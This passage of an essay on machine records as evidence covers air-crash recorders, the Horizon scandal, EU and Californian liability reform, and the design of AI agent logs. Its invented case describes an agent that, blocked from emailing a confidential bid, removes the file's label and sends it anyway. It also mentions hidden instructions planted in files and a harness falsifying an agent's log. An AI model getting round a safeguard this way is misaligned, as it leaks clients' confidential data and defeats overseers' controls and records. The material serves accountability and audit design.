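Each plane's flight recorder also stored the reading that MCAS had ignored, so it is unusually easy to work out what a different design would have done. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by almost 60 degrees on the Ethiopian flight and by about 21 on the Lion Air flight, so the redesigned MCAS would have stayed off on both. The pilots would still have had to deal with false stall warnings and unreliable instruments, but MCAS would not have kept moving the stabilizer to force the nose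 down.

The Lion Air recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew met the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and reached Jakarta safely. The two flights are close to a natural experiment, and both sides could have used the comparison in court. Boeing could have argued that a competent crew could handle the failure. The families could have replied that the earlier crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and that a design should not depend on such luck.

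The data did not show why the Ethiopian sensor had failed. In their final report in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB and its French counterpart thought that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Both explanations fit a sudden jump in the readings. The disagreement could have mattered to the sensor's manufacturer, which at least one family had sued. It mattered much less to the case against Boeing, because relying on one sensor was dangerous regardless of why it failed.

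### Flight data as evidence of suffering

In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages over the Ethiopian Airlines crash, as Claims Journal reported, and it settled most of the claims. The few trials that followed were only about the amount of compensation, so no American jury has decided whether Boeing's MCAS flight-control software was defective.

The flight data still mattered because the families wanted compensation for what passengers had gone through before they died. Boeing asked the court in Chicago to exclude evidence of this experience as speculative. According to FindLaw, Boeing argued that death was instantaneous, and its medical expert said the impact came faster than a brain can process pain. This addressed the impact but not the minutes before it. Koenig (2023) reported in *Pain, terror can be considered in Boeing Max crash, judge rules* that the aircraft repeatedly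 dived and climbed before a last plunge at nearly 700 mph.

Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed evidence of suffering before impact in *In re Ethiopian Airlines Flight ET 302 Crash* (2023), but excluded speculation about conscious pain on impact. He found enough evidence to infer that the passengers had "experienced pre-impact fright and terror". The distinction makes sense because the flight recorder could give experts data on how the aircraft moved until the end, but could not show whether anyone was conscious for a fraction of a second afterwards.

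The first trial, in November 2025, concerned Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Her family's lawyer, Shanin Specter, called four witnesses on the final minutes, and Boeing called one. Specter told ArcaMax that the experts broadly agreed that the last two and a half minutes were extremely rough and ended in a 25-second dive. Such exact timings almost certainly came from flight data. The two sides still disagreed about how the motion had affected the people on board, and CBS News reported that Boeing denied that passengers were physically injured before impact. Flight recorders measure acceleration at their sensors, but they don't record whether a particular passenger was injured or afraid.

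Specter's side suggested damages of $80 million to $230 million, and Boeing's lawyer suggested $11.95 million, according to The Standard's *US jury*. The jury deliberated for about two hours (The Washington Times, 2025) and awarded $28.45 million, including $10 million for Garg's pain and suffering. Boeing agreed to pay $35.8 million, including interest, FLYING reported.

In May 2026 a second jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old who worked for a health nonprofit. The award included $21 million for her pain, suffering and distress on the flight, $16.5 million for her family's loss of companionship and $12 million for their grief (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*). *US jury awards family of Boeing 737 MAX crash victim $49.5 million* (Daily Mirror, 2026), a Reuters story, gives the same figures.

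The two women died on the same flight, but the second jury valued its passenger's suffering at more than twice as much as the first did. The gap shows that a precise record of an aircraft's movements does little to narrow the range of damages jurors might award for terror. It doesn't mean that either jury misread the data, since they heard different lawyers and perhaps different testimony.

Boeing also won a case over the 737 MAX in May 2026, against LOT Polish Airlines. LOT had accused it of fraud, so the jury had to consider what Boeing had told the airline about the aircraft and whether that was deceptive. Flight recorders don't capture what a manufacturer tells its customers. The verdict is not evidence that MCAS was safe, because a company can sell a dangerous design without lying to a particular customer.

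### Air France 447

French courts have reached opposite conclusions from the same recordings. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. For almost two years, investigators had little more than floating wreckage and 24 automatic maintenance messages, which suggested that the aircraft's speed readings had become inconsistent. In May 2011, a search team recovered both flight recorders from a depth of about 2.4 miles.

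The recordings showed that ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and that the speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilot in the right-hand seat pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled, and fell for more than three minutes while he mostly kept pulling back on the controls.

The stall warning made matters worse. It stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was very low. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose for a moment, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The recorders captured this sequence, but only the pilot could have said whether it misled him.

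The recorder stored hundreds of measurements, but it also lacked what a court would need most, a full record of what the aircraft had shown the pilot who was flying. It stored the airspeed on the captain's display but not on that pilot's, and it did not store the position of the flight director bars, which indicate where a pilot should point the nose. Investigators had to reconstruct the bars by simulation, and concluded that they might have encouraged him to keep pulling up. They recommended that recorders store both missing measurements in future, along with video of the instrument panel.

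The legal dispute was mainly about whether better probes, clearer information or more training would have prevented the crash, as prosecutors had to show. Air crews had reported similar icing before 2009, and Airbus and Air France knew of it. The companies blamed the pilots' reactions. The recordings can support that defense, because the aircraft was still controllable when the autopilot disconnected. They can also support the accusation, because one would expect pilots to be bewildered if nobody had trained them for unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The flight data do not show what the same pilots would have done after better training.

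Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, and an appeal court revived it in 2021. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been negligent but saw no certain causal link between their negligence and the deaths.

After a second trial in the autumn of 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal instead convicted Air France and Airbus on May 21, 2026, and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Airways reported that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", which the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with the known danger of icing and with poor pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported.

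The appeal judges had no new recording from the aircraft, but they took a different view of how much the companies should have learned from the earlier incidents and how certain it was that better training would have changed the outcome. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the flight data if it means that the pilots' actions played no part, but it makes sense as a legal judgment that the companies had put the pilots in a situation they had not been prepared to handle.

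### Qantas 72 and the missing trigger

In the Qantas case, investigators worked out almost the whole chain of events but not what started it. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, another Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less than three minutes later. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The two dives injured 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, and the crew landed at a remote Australian airfield.

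The flight data soon showed that the pilots had made no such input. It also contained brief, false spikes in the angle of attack, all from one of the three units that supply the aircraft's computers with air and motion data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that the unit had been mislabeling its data. The code for an altitude of 37,000 feet, read as an angle, matched one spike of about 50 degrees.

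The flight-control computers should have ignored these spikes. When one sensor suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then checked the sensor again. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, they treated it as valid and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, even though the aircraft was not stalling. Airbus's engineers had not foreseen two spikes with that spacing, and the company later changed the software.

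Nobody found out why the unit had begun to mislabel its data. Its self-tests had not detected the problem, and investigators could not reproduce it in the laboratory. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, electromagnetic interference and a high-energy particle from space, but the evidence did not establish any of them as the cause. They knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million operating hours for units of that type.

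This gap would matter a great deal in a claim against the unit's manufacturer, since a plaintiff could not say what was wrong with the unit. It would matter much less in a claim against Airbus, because the control software was supposed to tolerate a faulty unit and the investigators had shown how it failed to.

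## Who bears the burden when the cause cannot be shown

The injured person has the burden of proof, so the maker usually wins if its machine keeps no record of why it acted, or keeps one that only the maker can read. For this reason, a Qantas passenger would have struggled in a claim against the maker of the faulty unit.

A plaintiff can fail to prove the cause of an injury even if the maker did nothing wrong with the data. Roland Mracek lost his case although his surgeon's robot had shown error messages and stopped working. In the Tesla touchscreen case, Insurance Journal reported, the driver argued that the car's logs did not capture every malfunction, but she had no evidence to rule out other causes on a snowy, icy road. American sanctions for lost data do not help plaintiffs when the product was never built to record the data, because no evidence has been lost.

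When the evidence is evenly balanced, courts have long preferred to leave the loss with the injured person rather than make a defendant pay without proof. That preference is easier to defend when both sides had a similar chance of finding out what happened.

### Inferring the cause from the accident

Judges have sometimes treated an accident as evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool merchant's upper window onto a passer-by, who did not know what anyone inside had been doing. The English court held that a barrel would not fall from a window unless someone had been careless, so the merchant had to explain what happened. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

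American courts usually let a plaintiff rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence only if it is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence. The plaintiff must also rule out other likely causes, including their own conduct, and the suspected negligence must fall within the defendant's duty to the plaintiff. Older decisions required the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. In most states, a plaintiff who meets the test gets to a jury, which may infer negligence but does not have to. A few states presume negligence and require the defendant to rebut that presumption.

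In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court applied res ipsa loquitur to a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not say who had hurt him because he had been unconscious, so the court expected the doctors and nurses to explain. A patient injured in robotic surgery is in much the same position. But many courts have confined *Ybarra* to similar facts, and a manufacturer could argue that it was not in the operating room.

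Complex software makes the first requirement hard to meet. Jurors know from experience that careful people do not drop barrels out of windows, but they have no comparable experience of software that identifies objects in a camera image. A carefully tested program can still fail in a scene that nobody foresaw. Exclusive control is also hard to show when a human is operating the machine. In Key Largo, George McGee had a hand on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator, so Tesla was not in sole control of the car.

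Under the malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff does not have to prove negligence. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the best-known version in 1998, in section 3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A jury may infer that a product was defective when it was sold, without knowing what the defect was, if the accident was of a kind that product defects ordinarily cause. The evidence must also show that the accident was not solely the result of causes other than such a defect. For example, if the steering of a new car locks on a dry, straight road, the driver does not have to identify which part broke.

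The doctrine works best when a product fails to do something it was obviously meant to do, as when a surgical robot's arms stop responding. It may work less well for a car that does not brake for a truck parked side-on, because the maker may never have designed the car to do so. Other causes are also difficult to exclude when a person shares control, since operator error is nearly always a plausible explanation. Software updates make it harder to infer that a defect existed at the time of sale, because a car that fails in its third year may be running code written after the driver bought the car.

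Plaintiffs have succeeded with circumstantial evidence in software cases. In October 2013, in the California federal case in which Toyota attacked Michael Barr's report, Judge James Selna denied the company summary judgment. The experts for the driver, Ida St. John, could not identify the exact software error behind her crash. Selna applied Georgia law and held that a jury could infer a defect from the rest of the evidence, including testimony that such a failure might leave no trace. Barr's review thus helped St. John even though it did not prove what had happened in her car, but few plaintiffs can afford such a review.

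### The English presumption that computers work

In the American cases, the machine's record is missing or incomplete. English law has had trouble with cases where a computer produces a clear record and the court assumes it is right.

From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act kept a computer document out of a trial unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this test on the Law Commission's advice. Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. If someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the burden returns to the party relying on the document.

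The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby wrote in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption that a computer was working correctly speeds up litigation by avoiding technical examination of every system. But Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission wrongly generalised from simple breathalysers. A technician can check a breathalyser against a sample of known strength, but this doesn't work for a national accounting system because it may process millions of transactions correctly and still fail in a rare combination of events.

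The law in civil cases is less clear. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) says that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil provision and no presumption replaced it. Yet civil judges had been making a similar assumption for decades. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), which concerned a collision at a junction, the Court of Appeal presumed that the traffic lights were working unless there was evidence otherwise.

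### What the Horizon error records showed

The Post Office scandal showed how much damage this assumption can do. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed shortfalls at their branches, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover them, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. According to Mayer Brown, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

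Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington and had repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about unexplained shortfalls. In 2007 he defended a civil claim for about £26,000 in the High Court without a lawyer or an expert. The judge held that Castleton had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong, and found that Horizon had been working properly. An order to pay £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

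Castleton was later one of 555 claimants in *Bates v Post Office*. Outside investors funded the case, so the claimants could afford a computer expert, Jason Coyne. He examined Fujitsu's known error log, which described faults in Horizon and how support staff should deal with them, and its separate records of individual incidents. The Post Office had at first resisted handing over the error log.

A subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, encountered one of the faults in October 2015. She tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not clear, so she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 cases of the same duplication over the previous five years. Without those records, a court would have seen only a £24,000 shortfall.

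In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that bugs in both that version and its successor had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

The error records gave courts a good reason to stop assuming that Horizon was accurate, although they did not prove that a bug had caused every claimant's shortfall. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

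An honest prosecutor would have disclosed the errors, but the presumption made the Post Office's failure to do so much more damaging. A defendant needed the error log to show that Horizon might be faulty, but needed some sign of a fault to persuade a court to order disclosure of the log. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that the subpostmasters lacked the expertise in computing and forensic accounting to rebut the presumption themselves.

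### Where English reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. BCS, the professional body for IT, called it "increasingly unfit", according to Computer Weekly. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, wanted to require developers and prosecutors to prove that software was reliable.

The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, leaving out what a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyzer readings. A car's event log would be hard to classify under that test. Its speed readings look like recordings, but an entry for a pedestrian 116 feet ahead is the software's inference.

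Members of the House of Lords twice tried to change the law by amending a bill on victims and courts. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. She withdrew the amendment and in March proposed a milder one, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted unchallenged computer evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the chamber that the justice minister seemed determined to use court rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament, he also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that criminal justice there had "not ground to a halt". Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment too.

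The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has been cautious. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer was working. That objection is fair against section 69, which today could apply to every text message and email, but weaker against Chakrabarti's second proposal. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft rules are meant to make lawyers follow two existing provisions, on business records and on statements produced by machines. One of these provisions expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

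Even those modest rules were missing from the next set, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which took effect in October and did not change the part on hearsay, where the committee had planned to put them. Rules of this kind may not be able to abolish the presumption anyway. In June the committee agreed that it had no power to decide when expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law (the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes*), and the presumption is common law too. Arbuthnot had also asked whether the civil rules would follow. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone can challenge a system's output without proper access to the system, and the draft rules do not seem to answer that question.

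### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses access to evidence and the burden of proof together. Member states must change their product liability laws to comply by December 9, 2026. The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, a date the EU clarified in a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, so for several years most crashes in Europe will involve cars that the new rules do not cover.

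The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. According to its preamble, developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) noted. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data they do not use for work, so B2C2 and VWM could not have used the directive to recover their trading losses.

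An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But under Article 9, a person with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and can protect them. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. This could help when only the manufacturer can decode a log, or when test files are unlabeled, as in *Alcala*.

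Article 10 lists the situations in which a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The directive does not specify how, so the last column below gives the most likely ways.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the maker could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Prove from other evidence that the product was safe |
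| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Show that the breach did not make the product unsafe |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Show that the product worked properly and the user caused the event |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Show that the harm had another cause or would have happened anyway |
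| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or disprove what the court presumed |

The third trigger closely resembles the malfunction doctrine. The last trigger has no close American equivalent, and its effect depends on what "likely" means. If "likely" means a probability above 50 percent, the trigger adds little in Ireland, where that is already the civil standard. It would help claimants much more under Germany's stricter standard.

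### A crash with a gap in the log

An invented case shows how the presumptions could work. One night in 2028, a car with driver assistance, travelling at 31 mph, hits Claire as she cycles across a road in Lyon. The manufacturer sold the car in 2027, so the directive applies. The log shows that driver assistance was on and that neither the driver nor the software braked. It should also list the objects the camera software detected, but that list is blank for the last four seconds.

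Claire's claim is plausible because a car designed to help its driver avoid collisions hit her without slowing down. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the missing entries. If the manufacturer has them on a server and does not produce them, the court must presume that the car was defective. If the car never stored them, there is nothing to disclose and this presumption does not apply. The directive does not say what happens if the manufacturer deleted the entries, so national courts will have to decide whether deleted evidence was still "at the defendant's disposal".

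If the car never stored the entries, although a regulation required it to, that might not help Claire either. A safety violation counts only if the rule is meant to prevent the harm she suffered, and recording rules exist mainly to help people investigate crashes. She would also struggle to show an obvious malfunction, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road and the maker had never promised that the car would stop for every cyclist. Her case would be much stronger if the car had accelerated toward her with nobody touching the pedal.

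That leaves the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. The software is secret and the crucial seconds are missing, so Claire can probably show the difficulty. She still needs evidence that a defect is likely. Her expert tests the same model at night and finds that it fails to detect a dummy cyclist in dark clothing in seven runs out of ten. If the court decides people are entitled to expect better, it can presume the car was defective. The manufacturer could respond with its own tests, or show that conditions in Lyon were much easier for the camera than on the test track.

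The court would then presume that the defect caused her injuries, because a collision like hers is typical of a car that does not detect cyclists. The manufacturer's best defense would be that no car could have stopped in time. At 31 mph, with half a second's delay and hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 63 feet to stop. If footage from a street camera shows that Claire was visible from 100 feet away, that defense fails. If she came out from behind a van 45 feet away, even a car that detected her would have hit her, but at about 21 mph, and doctors would have to say how much less serious her injuries would have been.

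The manufacturer could not reduce its payment to Claire by blaming the driver, although it might recover some of the money from the driver afterwards. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the Florida jury divided the fault. Claire's own fault, such as riding without lights, could still reduce her award.

If a software update two years after the sale had caused the defect, and the manufacturer still controlled the software, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the car was safe when it left the factory. This rule avoids the timing problem in the American malfunction doctrine. In most member states, however, the manufacturer could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product.

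### The abandoned AI directive and California's AB 316

The European Commission also proposed a law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A company that loses money because of someone else's trading software therefore still depends on national law, without the directive's rules on disclosure and causation.

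California has chosen a narrower reform. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused it autonomously. If an AI agent wiped a customer's files, for example, its developer could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 does not create a presumption or shift the burden of proof. Defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. A developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behavior, which in practice may be close to the argument the law forbids. The law would not help a plaintiff with a blank log, who would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm.

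### Should the maker lose when the log is blank?

The argument for easing the burden is mainly that the manufacturer controls the evidence. It decides, before anyone is hurt, what its product will record and who can read it. If the injured person always loses when the log is blank, a company can reduce its legal risk by recording less. Injured people can't protect themselves by keeping better records, but a manufacturer can often add a few fields to a log cheaply.

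Manufacturers reply that a blank log does not prove they were at fault. Suppose 100 crashes leave equally uninformative logs, and a defect caused 30 of them while driver error caused the other 70. If the injured people always lose, those hurt in the 30 crashes caused by the defect get nothing. If the manufacturer always loses, it pays for 70 crashes that its product did not cause, and it either raises the price or stops selling the product. Either response could lead to more deaths if the product prevents more crashes than it causes.

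The directive is much closer to the first outcome than its critics tend to suggest. If nothing distinguishes the 100 crashes, a defect is only 30 percent likely in each, so the presumption for difficult cases would normally not apply. Claimants would need more evidence, such as test results or a pattern of similar failures. The main risk for manufacturers is that judges will accept technical complexity in place of that evidence. The directive also protects claimants less when a company deliberately records very little, because the company then has nothing to withhold and avoids the presumption for nondisclosure.

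Trade secrets are a more legitimate concern than cases like *Alcala* may suggest. A rival could learn a great deal from a manufacturer's source code or test results, and a company might settle a weak claim to avoid disclosing them. But courts can limit who sees the material. Barr's team found the flaw in the Camry's software while working in Toyota's guarded code room, and most of the software stayed secret. Horizon's error records mostly described faults and workarounds, which would have helped Castleton a great deal even though a competitor would have had little use for them.

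Insurance can compensate injured people before anyone settles the dispute over causes. In France, Claire would normally claim first from the car's insurer, which must compensate injured cyclists almost regardless of fault. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 similarly makes the insurer pay first when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The directive lets an insurer that has taken over an injured person's claim sue the manufacturer. The insurer would have the same blank log, but it could afford an expert and might have dozens of similar crashes to compare.

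## What an AI agent's log should record

An insurer comparing dozens of crashes still needs each car to have recorded useful data, so the manufacturer has to set up that recording before anyone is hurt. Developers of AI agents have to do the same with their logs, and the earlier cases show which records courts and investigators have lacked.

Agents are easier to log than cars because their actions can be recorded without sensors. An agent acts through tool calls, which are individual actions in outside software, such as sending an email or querying a database. Each call passes through the harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, so the harness can save every call.

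### Fields drawn from the earlier cases

Each row of the table starts from something that a court, an expert or an investigator had trouble establishing.

| What was hard to establish | Missing record | What an agent's log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Why Autopilot aborted before the Key Largo crash | A cause for the abort | Every error, refusal and stop, with its cause |
| Whether the driver's foot had disabled the emergency brake | The state of each safety function | Permissions and safeguards in force at each step, and every override |
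| Whether the braking software knew about the pedestrian | Which program received the detection | Inputs retrieved, and the model or tool that received them |
| Whether a stopped task had held a Camry's throttle open | A fault record made outside the failed program | Regular status entries from a separate program |
| What B2C2 changed in its trading code on the day of Quoine's error | A dated copy of each version | Model, software and settings versions for each run |
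| What B2C2's "deep price" was for | A note of its purpose from the time | The instructions of the user and the developer, word for word |
| What the Air France pilot saw on his display | A recording of his instruments | What a human approver saw, and what they answered |
| Whether £8,000 had reached a post office once or four times | A link between each entry and the event behind it | A unique identifier for each tool call, with its arguments and result |
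| Whether Tesla had received the crash snapshot | A record that outsiders could read | A published format, and a copy outside the developer's control |

The log should record each tool call's result as well as its arguments, which are the details the agent supplies, such as a recipient or an amount. The Ethiopian Airlines recorder similarly stored the stabilizer's position alongside the command. An agent may request a refund that the payment system rejects, and if the log included only the request, it would look as if the customer got the money.

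The log has to record the permissions and versions in force when the agent acted. Developers update models and settings often, so an expert who examines the agent a year later may be testing a different system.

Some useful log fields would not be apparent from crash cases. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of people applying for consumer credit. The system logged its tool calls, but nobody could trace them to the decisions on particular applicants. An outdated policy had also stayed in the document store, so the agents demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Every log entry should therefore have a case number, and the log should identify the version of each document the agent retrieved.

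A developer can also save the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. The trace is weaker evidence of why the model acted than a tool call is of what it did.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, proposed two measures of how much a log preserves about the actions that matter under an organization's rules, including tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs to other agents.

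The action coverage rate is the share of those actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity measures how much of the detail needed to reconstruct an action the log keeps. It is calculated as a share for each logged action, then averaged across all of them.

Suppose an agent takes 20 relevant actions and its log lists 18 of them, so coverage is 90 percent. If reconstructing each action requires eight details and the log keeps only two, the time and the name of the tool, fidelity is 25 percent. An engineer would know roughly what the agent did but could not reconstruct any single action.

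A log needs good scores on both coverage and fidelity, because fidelity measures only the actions that appear in the log. Deleting the sparsest entries would raise fidelity but lower coverage. A log can also score well on both and still lack a crucial detail. An entry with seven of the eight details scores 88 percent, but if the missing one is the recipient of an email, the entry is nearly useless in a dispute over who received it. Nian and colleagues make a similar point about rules. If a rule requires approval before a payment and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check compliance from the log, however many events it contains.

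Coverage is also hard to measure because the log alone does not show what is missing from it.

### The email with the wrong attachment

An invented case, adapted from a scenario from Nian and colleagues, shows how these gaps can affect a lawsuit. An architecture firm holds a client's confidential bid for a building site. Priya, an employee, asks the firm's AI agent to send the site plan to Martin, an outside surveyor, and the agent also attaches the bid. Martin also works for a rival bidder. The client loses the site and sues the firm, and the firm blames the agent's developer.

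A minimal log might contain only "10:02:42, send email, success". That entry shows that the agent sent an email at that time, and Martin's copy could show what he received, but neither shows how the bid came to be attached. Priya may have asked for it, or the agent may have chosen the wrong file. One of the files may have contained hidden text that told the agent to attach the bid, or someone may have read the message and approved it. Each explanation could make a different person or company responsible.

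A full log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Priya tells the agent to send Martin the site plan |
| 10:02:09 | The agent opens the project folder and reads the plan and the bid |
| 10:02:14 | The agent tries to email both files, and a rule blocks the bid as confidential |
| 10:02:20 | The agent saves a copy of the bid without its confidential label |
| 10:02:21 | The screen asks Priya to approve two attachments, without naming them |
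| 10:02:41 | Priya approves |
| 10:02:42 | The agent emails both files, and the mail server accepts the message |

If the approval request and Priya's answer count as one action, the agent's run contained five relevant actions. The thin log covers one of them, or 20 percent. Its entry includes the time, tool and result but not the recipient, attachments or approval. That is three of six details, so its fidelity is 50 percent.

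The full log shows that Priya never asked for the bid and that her approval is a poor defense for the developer, because the approval screen did not name the files. The entry for the blocked attempt matters most, because it shows that the agent got around a safeguard that had worked. Without that entry, the final email would look like an ordinary mistake. The entry also helps establish what would have prevented the disclosure, since a rule that stopped the agent from removing labels would have kept the bid from being sent.

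The log would not show why the agent removed the label, although an expert could search the saved files for hidden instructions. It also could not show whether the rival used the bid or whether the client would otherwise have won.

### What existing agent systems keep

Nian and colleagues conclude that most existing agent systems could not support confident answers to such questions. In the earlier work they surveyed, records often omitted retries, approvals and handoffs, and only two of the approaches they examined protected records against tampering.

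The measurements by Nian and colleagues are less direct. Their scanner found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scanner counted security weaknesses, not missing log entries, and they did not report coverage or fidelity for any deployed agent. They built the scanner themselves and looked at no commercial products.

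In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked sixteen agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and found none that kept a record outsiders could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. They also ran the unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, its records left out tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent accepts one call at a time, so when the model sent several together, it rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

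A court might well want to know what the model had tried to do in the rejected calls, even though they never ran and so could not have harmed anyone. It would want to know about the agent's blocked attempt to email the bid for the same reason.

### Why a signed log can be incomplete

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, usually by using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the recipient in entry 40, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

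Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent this, the developer can regularly give the latest hash to another organization, which can later compare it with the log. A digital signature also lets outsiders confirm who issued the entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only storage, hash chains, and signatures.

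A matching hash would help to authenticate a log in court because it is good evidence that nobody has altered the entries since the hash was computed. The entries could still have been inaccurate or incomplete when the software wrote them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a constructed case in which a firm's agent log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signature and hash chain are valid. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Checking the agent's log more carefully cannot settle which of these happened, because a log that omits an email is identical to one from a month in which nobody sent it.

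Dai and colleagues tested the same weakness on working software. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and made the harness falsify the log while writing it. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

In a separate test with altered records, careful reading also missed many of the alterations. One AI reader noticed 49 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the genuine records, while a human panel noticed 37 percent. Comparing each record with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 genuine records. These were short coding tasks in a controlled environment, where the second record could capture everything that passed between the harness and the model. In other settings,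 an outside record may cover only some of an agent's actions. A mail gateway, for example, would not record a bank transfer.

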